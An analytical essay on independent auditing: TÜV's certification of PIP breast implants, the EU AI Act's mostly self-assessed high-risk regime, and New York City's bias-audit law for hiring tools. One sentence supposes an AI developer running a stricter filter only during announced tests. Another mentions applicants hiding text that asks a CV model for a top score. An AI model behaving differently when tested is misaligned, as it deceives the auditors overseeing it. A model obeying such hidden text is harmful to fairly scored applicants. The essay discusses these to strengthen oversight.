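Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, sued TÜV for €40,000. EU law allowed a notified body to visit a manufacturer without warning, test products and demand any information it needed. Germany's federal court asked the EU's highest court whether the law also required it to take these steps.

In *Elisabeth Schmitt contre TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records. But if there was evidence that a device might break the rules, the notified body had to take all the steps necessary to establish whether the device could keep its certificate. The court also held that notified bodies exist to protect patients, but it left the conditions under which patients could claim damages to national law.

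Under this rule, an auditor who announces every visit and never opens the purchase records will rarely have a duty to look further, because they will find few warning signs. French judges limited this problem by counting warning signs in records that the auditors had access to, even if the auditors had missed them.

The French courts took a decade to settle whether TÜV was at fault. The Cour d'appel de Paris (2021) traces the dispute to 2013, when a commercial court in Toulon found TÜV liable. An appeal court in Aix-en-Provence found no fault in 2015, and the Cour de cassation overturned that ruling in 2018. In another set of cases, the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence upheld provisional payments of €3,000 each to 13,456 women, about €40 million in total (*Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon*, 2021). In 2023 the Cour de cassation confirmed that TÜV was at fault, but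 sent the question of damages to another appeal court because the judges in Aix had held TÜV responsible from April 2001, before the fraud began. Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025), in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, cite two rulings from 2024 that certifiers can be liable for failing to make surprise visits.

German courts judged the same conduct differently. Every German court that had decided a PIP case before the Schmitt ruling rejected the claims against TÜV, according to the National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*. Nobody had compared the gel with the implants, but the French and German courts disagreed about what TÜV had checked. The German proceedings recorded that TÜV had never consulted PIP's business records, while the French judges found that its auditors had checked the purchasing department.

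The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017) replaced the old rules and made surprise visits compulsory. Notified bodies that audit a manufacturer's quality system must make one at least every five years, in addition to their regular checks, and test a sample of products. For the riskiest devices they must also check, where appropriate, that the quantities of material match the number of finished products, a comparison that would have exposed PIP. The manufacturer still chooses and pays the notified body.

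PIP's fraud lasted more than seven years. With a surprise visit required once every five years, the company would have faced at least one, but perhaps not until the fifth year of the fraud.

### Rotation, surprise and liability

Gujarat's old system limited an audit firm to three years at the same plant, but this rotation did not make the system work. The next firm also wanted the plant's business, so it had the same reason to be lenient. Rotation may still help against personal loyalty. In the Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 22-11.541* (2023), a second PIP ruling, the judges faulted TÜV's French subsidiary because its auditors had played down the problems they found and had grown steadily closer to the manufacturer. The 2017 regulation generally limits a lead auditor to three consecutive years with one manufacturer, but the manufacturer can keep the same notified body.

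Surprise visits can reveal pollution that even an independent auditor could miss on a scheduled visit. Auditors under Gujarat's new system still arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could turn on its filters for the day. An honest auditor would then have reported an accurate reading that was lower than usual. An AI developer could similarly run a stricter filter during an announced test. Its auditor therefore needs records from ordinary days, or the right to test the product as customers receive it, without notice.

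Liability gives auditors a reason to be careful even if no regulator checks them, and it can compensate victims. But it works slowly and can exceed what an auditor can pay. In 2018 a lawyer for PIP's victims put the potential claims at €6 billion, or €15,000 for each of 400,000 patients, according to the French medical newspaper Le Quotidien du Médecin. TÜV said at the time that it could not have detected the fraud within the tasks the rules gave it. A small firm that audits AI developers would go bankrupt long before paying €6 billion. In Gujarat a bad report only reduced the auditor's fee, but the auditor could expect that within the year.

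### Should companies choose their auditors?

The strongest argument for letting companies choose their auditors is expertise. A manufacturer knows which auditors understand its product, and an auditor who stays for years doesn't have to learn the product again for each audit. The measurements in Gujarat were standardised, so any certified firm could take them. Very few firms can examine a frontier AI model, and a random draw could select one that needs months to learn how the developer works. Duflo and colleagues accept this point for complex audits and suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year.

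A qualified auditor may still fail to use its expertise and miss a crude fraud, even at a company it has known for years. TÜV had known PIP for more than a decade, and the check it missed required little knowledge of medicine. We can't tell from one scandal how often notified bodies fail, since courts rarely examine the audits that went well.

Companies also worry that assigned auditors will slow them down. The evidence from Gujarat is somewhat reassuring, since about as many plants filed their reports under the new system as under the old one. But an AI developer that releases a model every few months has tighter deadlines than a textile plant. A regulator could assign each developer an auditor for a fixed term of, say, three years, so that no release has to wait for the regulator to choose one.

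Confidentiality matters more for AI developers than for most companies, because an auditor may see unreleased models or details of how to get past a safeguard. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material only to some members of the audit team, on the developer's premises and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. This would work whether the developer or the regulator picked the team. A developer could also have the right to reject an auditor who works for a competitor, but not to choose the auditor.

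There are still few rules on the independence of frontier AI auditors. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between audit work and industry. They also propose standard contract terms to stop developers from shopping for a lenient auditor, and call for urgent work on other ways of paying auditors. These measures are milder than Gujarat's and would be easier to introduce while there are few auditors to assign, but they would not show whether a particular audit was accurate.

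Legislators who let AI companies choose their own auditors should at least pay someone else to repeat part of the work. Gujarat's old system shows how badly audits can go when companies choose the auditor and nobody checks the work. Repeating an AI test is in one respect easier than repeating a pollution reading, because a chimney's emissions can change within days while a stored model stays the same. But the developer has to keep the exact version that the auditor tested, with its filters and settings, and let the second team run it.

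## High-risk systems under the EU AI Act: safeguards mandated, mostly assessed by the provider

The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, uses much of the product-safety regime, including notified bodies, under which TÜV assessed PIP's breast implants. But for most of the uses it lists as high-risk, the Act lets the company that sells the AI system assess it alone.

Suppose a software company with 120 employees sells a tool that reads CVs. A supermarket chain uses it to score 20,000 job applications a year, and its recruiters read only the 5,000 with the highest scores. The Act calls the software company the provider and the supermarket chain the deployer, and puts most duties on the provider.

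Annex III of the Act lists eight areas of high-risk use, including employment, which covers filtering job applications. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), who work for Germany's accreditation body, explain in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* that a listed system is exempt from the high-risk category if it does not materially influence a decision, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task. A program that only converts CVs to a common format might qualify. The scoring tool would not, because it determines which CVs a recruiter sees and because the exemption never covers systems that profile people. The Commission proposed to stop requiring providers that claim the exemption to register their systems in an EU database, but Cooley reports that legislators kept a simplified form of registration.

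### What the provider has to build

Articles 9 to 15 set the requirements for the system itself. The law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces them in full in *Chapter III*, its copy of the Act's original text.

| Article | The provider must | For the CV tool, this could mean |
|---|---|---|
| 9: risk management | identify, reduce and test for risks throughout the system's life | looking for groups of applicants that the tool wrongly rejects |
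| 10: data | use relevant and sufficiently representative data, and examine it for bias | checking whether the past hiring decisions in the training data favoured men |
| 11: documentation | write a technical file before sale and keep it up to date | describing how the tool calculates scores and how the company tested it |
| 12: logging | make the system record events automatically | storing each score with the version of the model that produced it |
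| 13: information | give the deployer usable instructions, including the system's limits | warning the chain that scores are unreliable for people with career gaps |
| 14: human oversight | enable people to understand, override and stop the system | letting a recruiter bring back a rejected applicant |
| 15: accuracy and security | achieve appropriate accuracy and resist errors and attacks | ignoring hidden text in which an applicant asks the model for a top score |

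Human oversight and resistance to attacks are safeguards, while the technical file and the logs mainly provide the evidence needed to check later whether those safeguards worked.

The oversight rule has the same gap as the nurse rule in the hospital example. A recruiter can override any score, but she never opens 15,000 of the CVs, so she has little reason to override their scores. The provider could narrow the gap by mixing some randomly chosen low-scoring CVs into her pile without showing her the scores. Article 14 requires oversight measures that match the risks and the context, which leaves the provider to decide whether to do this.

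### Acceptable to whom?

*Article 9*, the risk management rule published online by the European Commission, requires the provider to identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The provider must estimate these risks for normal use and foreseeable misuse, adopt measures against them, and test the system against metrics and thresholds defined in advance. The rule covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or technical information. Any remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable", but the article does not specify who makes this judgment, so a provider that assesses its own system makes it itself.

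Suppose 4,000 of the chain's applicants each year are qualified, half of them women. In tests, the tool wrongly rejects 8 percent of qualified men and 12 percent of qualified women. At those rates, it would wrongly reject 160 men and 240 women a year at this chain. The difference is four percentage points, so the tool passes if the provider set the limit at five points but fails if the limit is three. The Act specifies neither the limit nor the measure, so the provider could instead have compared the average scores of men and women, which might be almost equal.

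The provider chooses the size of the test as well. With 200 qualified men and 200 qualified women, the standard error, which is the typical size of chance variation in the measured difference, is

√(0.08 × 0.92 ÷ 200 + 0.12 × 0.88 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.030

or three percentage points. A four-point difference could then easily be chance. With 2,000 people in each group, the standard error falls to just under one point, and chance is no longer a plausible explanation. A company that tests less can therefore truthfully report that it found no statistically significant difference.

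Legislators had a reason to leave the threshold open, since no single number could suit both a CV tool and a system that helps run a power grid. Technical standards could fill in some of the detail. VDE, a German engineering association, describes a risk management standard, EN 18228, that puts safer design first, protective measures second and information for users last. A provider following it should retrain the model if it can, instead of adding a warning to the manual. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the provider must not sell the system. But the ranking does not set a threshold for acceptable risk, such as how many women a CV tool may wrongly reject.

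EU discrimination law also applies to the chain's hiring, regardless of what risk the provider accepted. A rejected applicant can sue, but she would first have to suspect that the tool discriminates, which is difficult when she sees only her own rejection.

### Keeping the tool in order

The Act's main control duty is in Article 17, as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 17 Quality Management System*. The provider must have a quality management system that ensures compliance with the Act, set out in written policies, procedures and instructions. These must include procedures for managing changes to the AI system. *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026), from the British standards body BSI, adds that the duty extends to design, data management, testing and monitoring after sale.

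An engineer at the software company might want to retrain the model on newer CVs. A good procedure would require her to repeat the tests for men and women, and someone outside her team to approve the results before the new version went live. An auditor could later sample these approvals, as with the threshold changes in the hospital.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, makes the quality system proportionate to the provider's size and lets more small firms comply with parts of it in a simplified way. Small firms must still reach the level of protection that the Act requires.

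A provider that builds its tool on another company's general-purpose model must agree in writing with that company on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply with the Act. Without such access, the provider might not notice that a model update had changed the tool's scores. The model's developer also has separate duties under the Act.

The second control duty starts after the system is sold. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 72 Post-Market Monitoring by Providers and Post-Market Monitoring Plan*, the provider must actively and systematically collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, which may come from deployers or other sources.

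Monitoring is harder for a CV tool than for the hospital's triage model. Patients the model misses often return to the hospital, but a good applicant whom the CV tool rejects takes a job elsewhere, and the chain never learns of the mistake. The tool may therefore appear excellent if the provider looks only at the people the chain hired.

The provider could instead ask recruiters to read a random sample of rejected CVs. The 15,000 rejected applications include 400 from qualified people, so a sample of 300 would contain about eight of them, perhaps five women and three men. Eight cases are enough to show that the tool rejects some qualified applicants, but far too few to show that it treats women worse. Comparing women with men would take several thousand CVs, or data pooled from many employers.

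The Act does not prescribe this kind of sampling. It originally required the Commission to write a binding template for monitoring plans, but the Omnibus replaced it with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties begin for CV tools.

### Three routes to the market

A provider must complete a conformity assessment before selling a high-risk system. The European Commission's *Article 43* sets out which procedure applies to each system.

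Systems in seven of the eight areas in Annex III, including employment, follow a procedure called internal control. Springlex's *Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control* lists only three checks, all done by the software company. The company verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17, examines its technical file to assess whether the tool meets the requirements, and checks that its design process and monitoring are consistent with the file. It then signs a declaration of conformity, applies the CE mark and registers the tool. No outsider reads the technical file unless an authority asks for it.

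The eighth area is biometrics, which includes face recognition. A provider that has fully applied harmonised standards (technical standards with a special legal status) can choose between internal control and a notified body. If the standards don't exist, or the provider has applied only part of them, it must use a notified body unless it relies on "common specifications", which are rules the Commission can write as a fallback.

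Most of the standards are still unfinished, so if the duties applied today, most biometric providers would need a notified body. Once the standards are complete, those providers will be able to assess themselves. A precise standard gives an outside auditor something definite to check, so the Act makes outside checks optional just when they would become more reliable. The EU's reasoning is that a precise standard leaves a provider less to decide, but a provider can still depart from the standard, as PIP did from its approved design.

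AI in regulated products follows the third route. The hospital's triage model would probably count as medical device software, so the notified body that assesses the device would also check the AI requirements. Since the Omnibus, this assessment explicitly includes the quality management system. Where a product law lets manufacturers who follow harmonised standards assess themselves, they can still do so only if they also apply standards or common specifications that cover all the AI requirements.

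Jacobs and colleagues criticise this reliance on older product laws. AI in a product is high-risk only if the product's own law already requires an outside assessment, and they argue that this classification does not adequately account for risks specific to AI. They also question whether procedures designed for other products are suitable for assessing AI systems.

Some products are outside these procedures. Vehicles have their own approval rules, and the Omnibus has moved machinery into the same group. The Commission must add AI requirements to the machinery rules, and those requirements must apply by 2 August 2028.

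### What an outsider could find

The European Commission's *Annex VII* describes what a notified body does. The CV tool does not need one, but comparing the two procedures shows what its provider's declaration leaves unchecked.

| | Internal control (Annex VI) | Notified body (Annex VII) |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management system | The provider verifies its own system | An outsider assesses it and reviews planned changes |
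| Tests | The provider relies on its own results | An outsider can demand more tests, and must run its own if the provider's are unsatisfactory |
| Data | No outside access | Full access to training and test data where necessary |
| Model | No outside access | Access as a last resort |
| After sale | The provider checks its own monitoring | Periodic audits, access to premises and optional new tests |
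| Failure | The provider decides whether to sign | The outsider refuses the certificate and gives reasons |

In the example, a notified body that saw a test with only 200 women could demand one with 2,000. It could also look at how the company labelled the training data. If "good applicant" meant someone whom managers had later promoted, and the managers had mostly promoted men, the model would have learned to favour men. The notified body would then have to refuse the certificate, and the company would have to retrain the model before applying again. Under internal control, the company might find the same flaw, but it would decide for itself whether to delay its product.

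A notified body gets access to the model itself only after all other reasonable means have proved insufficient. Annex VII sets no minimum frequency for the periodic audits and does not mention surprise visits, unlike the current medical device rules. The provider chooses the notified body, as PIP did, and must declare that it has not applied to another one at the same time. This makes it harder to find a lenient assessor by trying several, but the provider can still look for one before it applies.

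The Omnibus changes this arrangement for a small group of systems. The AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, now supervises most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as well as AI systems within very large online platforms. If one of these systems needs an outside assessment before sale, the Commission is responsible for it and has a notified body carry it out on the Commission's behalf. The provider still pays the notified body directly, but the Commission can withdraw the task if the work is inadequate. This is the part of the Act closest to Gujarat's reformed audits. But most listed uses need no outside assessment, so the change will affect few systems beyond biometrics.

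### Harmonised standards

Auditors, providers and regulators all need more detail than the Act's "appropriate" accuracy or "sufficiently representative" data. The EU leaves most of this detail to CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards organisations whose committees draft documents by consensus. Once the Commission cites one of their standards in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that a provider following the standard meets the legal requirements it covers (a "presumption of conformity"), though they can still show that the system breaks the law.

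The Commission requested the AI standards in May 2023. CEN and CENELEC missed the first deadline of April 2025 and an extended deadline of August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

CEN-CENELEC finished the first standard, EN 18286, in July 2026. Its *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes the standard as a framework for the quality management system that Article 17 requires. *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*, an analysis by the law firm CMS, explains that the draft (then called prEN 18286) turns Article 17 into controls that an organisation can implement and audit. The standard gained legal effect on 14 October 2026, when the Commission's decision citing it appeared in the Official Journal, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology rules.

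The other standards were still in development that month. iTeh Standards' catalogue entry *prEN 18229-1* (2026) shows that the logging standard was a draft in July. VDE describes another planned document, prEN 18285, which would specify what evidence notified bodies should require for each part of the Act and help them reach consistent results.

The software company can therefore follow an official standard for its procedures, but not yet for most of what they should achieve. For example, it could have an orderly process for approving each new version of the model but no agreed measure of whether the model treats women fairly.

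The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced in late November that Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho had asked the Commission to make the development of these standards more transparent. The concern is reasonable, because a committee that chooses how to measure bias makes a political decision as well as a technical one.

In October 2026 the Commission proposed cutting the average time for writing a standard from six years to four and clarifying when it can use common specifications, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). Four years is still a long time in AI, since a committee that started work when OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022 would be finishing about now.

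### How an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate differs

Any organisation that develops or uses AI can already apply for outside certification under ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for managing AI. The organisation sets its own objectives and criteria for risk, within the standard's requirements, and a certification body checks whether it has and follows the management system that the standard describes.

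EN 18286 partly overlaps with ISO/IEC 42001, but it starts from a provider's legal duties for a particular kind of product and from risks to other people's health, safety and rights. A company could hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate while treating unfair rejections mainly as a risk to its reputation. The certificate also gives no presumption of conformity with the AI Act, because the Commission has not cited ISO/IEC 42001 in the Official Journal.

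The supermarket chain may therefore receive two documents with the tool. The first is an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, issued by an independent certifier that assessed the provider's management but did not certify that the tool meets the Act. The second is a declaration of conformity, which states that the tool meets the Act, but only the provider vouches for it. A careful buyer could ask for an independent test of the tool against the Act's requirements, though no law requires the provider to commission one.

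### Why the duties start late

The duties for systems listed in Annex III, including CV tools, were due to apply on 2 August 2026. Nine days before that date, the EU published the Digital Omnibus, which postponed them to 2 December 2027. It also postponed the duties for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

The opening paragraphs of the Omnibus attribute the delay to standards, guidance, national authorities and national arrangements for assessing conformity all being behind schedule. Legislators feared that companies would face much higher costs if they had to comply without this support. Cooley considers the missing standards the main reason for the delay to the Annex III rules.

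Providers of CV tools don't need an outside assessor, so a shortage of assessors cannot explain the delay for those tools. A shortage matters more for biometrics and products. Notified bodies that already assess products under certain other EU laws may check AI requirements during a transitional period if they meet certain conditions, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. A body that knows X-ray images well may know little about language models. A new list of codes will specify which kinds of AI each notified body is competent to assess, with separate entries for systems that process text, images or sound and for generative AI.

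The missing standards made compliance harder but not impossible, because standards are voluntary and a company can test its tool for unfair rejections without one. The weakness of the EU's approach was its reliance on private committees for the details, with no finished fallback when they were late. The new dates are fixed, so the duties will apply in December 2027 even if some standards are still missing. Unless the Commission prepares common specifications in time, companies may use the same arguments to ask for another delay.

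The Act also largely exempts systems that were on the market before the new dates, unless their design changes significantly. If the software company sells its first copy in November 2027, it can keep selling the same version for years without meeting the high-risk requirements. This gives companies a reason to release products early and then avoid major improvements. The exemption may not last long, because providers often update AI systems, but the provider is the first to judge whether an update is significant. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

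### Is self-assessment enough?

The legal scholars Nathalie Smuha and Karen Yeung criticised the Act in 2024 for leaving critical regulatory tasks largely to providers, without adequate oversight or redress. For example, the provider of the CV tool chooses the measure of fairness, the threshold and the size of the test, and then certifies that the result is good enough. Other scholars also object to assessment by notified bodies because, as Jacobs and colleagues note, these bodies have contracts with the providers they assess.

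Outside assessments cost money and many providers of listed systems are small, so one defence of the Act is that it is proportionate. Legislators extended some of the relief for small firms to companies with fewer than 750 employees and limited turnover or assets, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The number of people affected would be a better basis for requiring an outside check than the number of staff, because a company with 120 employees might sell a hundred employers a CV tool that rejects more than a million applications a year.

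Defenders can also point to market surveillance, the checks that public authorities carry out on products already on sale. Authorities can demand the technical file and order a provider to fix or withdraw a system. Where the AI Office is in charge, it can enter business premises, copy records, question staff and appoint independent auditors. These powers go further than a notified body's, and the company does not choose who uses them. The AI Office would supervise a CV tool that a frontier developer built on its own model. In the example, the model comes from another company, so a national authority is responsible. These authorities were set up late, which was one of the reasons for the delay.

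An authority also needs a reason to investigate. Biased rejections are hard to notice from outside, so many will not lead to complaints. Random inspections would not depend on complaints, and they would give every provider a reason to keep honest records.

How well the fines deter violations depends on the same inspections. The Act's original text, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), allows fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover for breaking the high-risk duties. The higher figure is the limit for large companies and the lower figure is the limit for small ones. The Omnibus extended the lower limit to the next size up. If the software company has a turnover of €20 million, its maximum fine is €600,000. Suppose proper testing costs €50,000 a year. The fine alone makes testing worthwhile only if the yearly chance of being caught and fined the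 maximum is at least 50,000 ÷ 600,000, or one in twelve. An order to withdraw the tool could cost the company far more and so may be a stronger deterrent, but it also depends on inspections.

The most practical defence of self-assessment is the shortage of qualified assessors, which justifies introducing outside assessments gradually but not leaving them out permanently. If every provider of a listed system needed a certificate by December 2027, some would face long waits and others would get a superficial check. Notified bodies are also unlikely to train specialists in hiring tools while the law creates no demand for them.

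Under Article 43, the Commission can extend all or part of the notified-body procedure to the other seven areas without a new law, though Parliament or the Council could object. In doing so, it takes into account how well internal control works and how many assessors are available. The Commission could proceed gradually, starting with the most widely used hiring tools and requiring only a check of the provider's data and tests.

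The Commission will need more than the providers' declarations to judge how well internal control works. It could have independent teams repeat the providers' tests on a random sample of self-assessed systems, as the colleges did with pollution readings in Gujarat. It could then publish how often the results differ.

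## Bias audits of hiring tools in New York City: an audit required without controls

From December 2027 the EU will require providers of CV-scoring tools to test and maintain them, but will let the providers judge the results. By contrast, New York City's Local Law 144 has since July 2023 required employers that use such tools to have an outsider measure them for bias every year and to publish a summary, but it requires very little else. The city was the first government to make bias audits of commercial algorithms compulsory, according to *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), so it has produced the first evidence of how such a law works.

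### Which tools and employers the law covers

The law applies to "automated employment decision tools". The definition, which CIO Dive quotes in full, covers software that uses machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI to produce a simplified output, such as a score or a recommendation. The law covers such a tool only if the employer uses that output to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making" in hiring or promotion.

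The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, narrowed this definition in its rules. The rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way.

Suppose two employers rent the same tool. The first gives the tool's score a weight of 40 percent and the interview and references 30 percent each, so it needs an audit. The second gives the interview 34 percent and the score and references 33 percent each, so it does not. Each employer decides for itself whether it needs an audit, and it does not have to register the decision or explain it to anyone. The same model could score a candidate at both companies, with a published audit at only one of them.

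The job must also be linked to the city. Crowell & Moring's *NYC Releases FAQs on Automated Employment Decision Law* lists jobs based at least part time in a New York office, fully remote jobs attached to one, and any job for which an employment agency in the city uses the tool.

### What a covered employer must do

An independent auditor must have examined the tool within the year before the employer uses it. The employer must post a summary of the latest results on its website and give candidates who live in the city at least ten business days' notice before using the tool. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) adds that the notice must identify the qualifications and characteristics the tool assesses. Candidates may ask for a different selection process, but the employer need not offer one unless another law requires it, for example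 to accommodate a disability.

Penalties range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, or $1,500 a day for 365 days. They note that the law does not specify whether a violation means one tool, one applicant or one job advertisement, so an employer cannot easily work out how much it could be fined.

All these duties fall on employers, although most employers rent their tools from software vendors. A city can regulate employers within its borders more easily than a software company based elsewhere. But the employer's auditor typically cannot examine the vendor's model or training data, and has to work mainly from figures on who applied and who advanced.

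### The impact ratio

The main figure in the audit is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. If a tool advances 40 percent of men and 24 percent of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.24 ÷ 0.40, or 0.60. The auditor calculates it for each sex, for each race or ethnicity category, and for combinations of the two. If the tool scores people rather than selecting them, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median instead of the selection rate.

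US federal agencies have long used the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that treats a ratio of selection rates below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. A ratio of 0.60 is well below that. But Local Law 144 does not adopt this or any other pass mark, and Cooley's *NYC Releases FAQ on City’s AEDT Law* (2023) confirms that the law requires no specific action in response to the results. The employer can publish the 0.60 and keep using the tool. Other laws still prohibit discrimination, and DCWP refers discrimination claims to the city's Commission on Human Rights.

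The impact ratio ignores who was qualified, which is a good reason not to make 0.8 a pass mark. The CV tool in the EU example wrongly rejects 8 percent of qualified men and 12 percent of qualified women. Its impact ratio among qualified applicants is 0.88 ÷ 0.92, or 0.96, even though it wrongly rejects women 1.5 times as often as men. A low ratio can also have a cause other than bias, such as a difference in relevant experience between the groups who applied. But the law does not require even an employer with a ratio of 0.60 to look for the cause, which it could have done without setting a pass mark.

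### The audit covers one moment

The supermarket chain from the EU example would need an audit if it hired in New York, because its recruiters never open the CVs with low scores. If half of its 20,000 applicants are women, and 4,800 women and 5,200 men score above the median, the impact ratio for women is 0.48 ÷ 0.52, or 0.92. But the recruiters read only the top 5,000 CVs. If 2,100 of those come from women and 2,900 from men, the ratio based on the CVs they read is 0.21 ÷ 0.29, or 0.72.

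An audit that treats the software as a scoring tool would report 0.92. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) criticises the published audits for relying on measures like this, which do not reflect how employers use the tools.

An audit result can go out of date even if the auditor chose the better measure. If recruiters read the top 10,000 CVs at the time of a January audit, the correct ratio is 0.92. If a manager tells them in March to read only the top 5,000, the ratio drops to 0.72 even though the model hasn't changed, but the January audit remains valid until the following January.

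As with the threshold changes in the hospital, a simple control would require someone to recalculate the ratios and approve a new cutoff before it takes effect. Local Law 144 does not require this control, a count of selections between audits, or a check when the vendor updates its model.

### Searching 391 employers' websites

Wright and colleagues tried to find out how many employers had published anything. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers as job seekers would, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers drew the sample mostly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about shops and restaurants.

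| Employers | Searched | Audit found | Notice found |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without open jobs there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had published both documents. The students did not submit applications, so they could not see notices that an employer sends only after someone applies. The researchers also emailed the employers to ask what they had missed, and found two more audits from the 26 replies. The table includes both.

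The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not use a covered tool, and others may have published an audit where the students couldn't find it. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is violating the law or is exempt from it. They therefore couldn't determine how many employers were required to comply.

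The notices also did little for job seekers. Employers put them in page footers, drop-down menus and lists of frequently asked questions, often among privacy policies and diversity statements. In some documents that the students mistook for notices, employers stated that they did not use such tools. None of the audit reports explained the figures well enough to help someone decide whether to apply.

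### What the published audits leave out

Gerchick and colleagues searched for much longer, from July 2023 to November 2024, and collected 44 reports covering 116 audits. They found audits for about 2 percent of the Fortune 500. According to an industry report, more than 98 percent of those companies use software to track applicants. Not all such software scores or ranks people, so the gap exaggerates how many audits are missing.

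The city keeps no public collection of audits, and the team spent hundreds of hours searching for them. Some employers and auditors replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address. One report disappeared before the researchers saved a proper copy, so they had to leave it out of their data.

The biggest gap in the audits themselves is missing information about applicants, many of whom do not state their sex or race. In a hypothetical audit, 400 men and 400 women state their sex, and the tool advances 160 of the men and 136 of the women. The published ratio is 0.34 ÷ 0.40, or 0.85. Another 200 applicants leave the question blank. If half of them are women, and the tool advances 45 of the men and 15 of the women, the true rates are 41 percent for men and 30.2 percent for women, and the ratio is 0.74. Gerchick and colleagues show that many audited tools could violate the four-fifths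 rule once missing applicants are counted. This means only that the data cannot rule out violations, and the true ratios could also be better than the published ones.

Employers may also use data pooled from several users of the same tool, provided they contribute their own. Pooling gives the auditor larger numbers, but it can hide one employer's bad result. Suppose ten employers of equal size each advance 40 percent of men. Nine advance 38 percent of women and the tenth advances 24 percent. The pooled rate for women is 36.6 percent, so all ten can publish a ratio of 0.92, even though the tenth employer's own ratio is 0.60.

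DCWP's rules let auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data, because ratios based on a few people are unreliable. In the reports that Wright and colleagues read, employers omitted a fifth of the ratios for this reason, mostly those for Indigenous groups. But a percentage limit can also exclude groups that are large enough to measure. Among the supermarket's 20,000 applicants, a group of 390 people falls below the limit, although a selection rate of 24 percent in a group that size has a standard error of only about two percentage points. A minimum number of people would have protected against chance results without excluding such groups.

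### One violation or seventeen

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of DCWP's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, gives the fullest summary. It was written for a consultancy that sells bias audits and would gain from stricter enforcement. Law firms that advise employers describe the same findings.

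DCWP reviewed 32 companies that had published audits and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff then reviewed the same companies and found 17 potential violations, which concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how employers posted the results. Nobody has established how many of the 17 were actual violations, because DCWP declined to investigate them all fully.

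The 32 companies came from lists that researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled, so they had all at least published something. The comparison shows that the agency read audits badly, but it does not cover the much larger number of employers that had published none.

DCWP relied mainly on complaints to find those employers. The Comptroller's staff tested the city's 311 hotline by calling about hiring tools, and 75 percent of their calls never reached the agency, as DLA Piper reports. One caller was told to complain to the employer. Even a perfect hotline would receive few complaints about employers that send no notice and post no audit, because candidates usually learn about a tool from the notice.

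DCWP's commissioner at the time, Vilda Vera Mayuga, told the City Council that the agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law (Mayuga 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). The city's technology office could have helped, but the Comptroller found that DCWP had hardly consulted it when judging particular tools and audits.

### Why most employers published nothing

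Of the 26 employers that replied to Wright and colleagues, 23 wrote that the law did not apply to them. These employers may not be typical, and the same answer could come from a company that uses no tool, one that gives its tool's score slightly less weight than the interview, or one that has misread the rules. Only the last of these is breaking the law. Another company replied that it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York. This also reduces the number of audits, though critics of the tools might consider it a success.

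Employers also have a reason to hide bad results, because a rejected candidate can use a published ratio of 0.60 as evidence in court. If an employer estimates a 1 percent chance of the maximum fine each year, its expected cost is about $5,500 a year, and a discrimination lawsuit can cost far more. Of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues found, only nine were below 0.8, which could mean that employers hide bad results or that most tools treat groups similarly.

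Interviews with auditors indicate that some employers withhold audits, but nobody knows how many. In a companion study, auditors told researchers that many of the tools on the market, possibly most, violate the four-fifths rule. Several had clients that paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. Auditors have a commercial interest in describing bias as common, but they gain little from inventing clients who break the law. One employer also took down a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though it may have stopped using the tool in New York.

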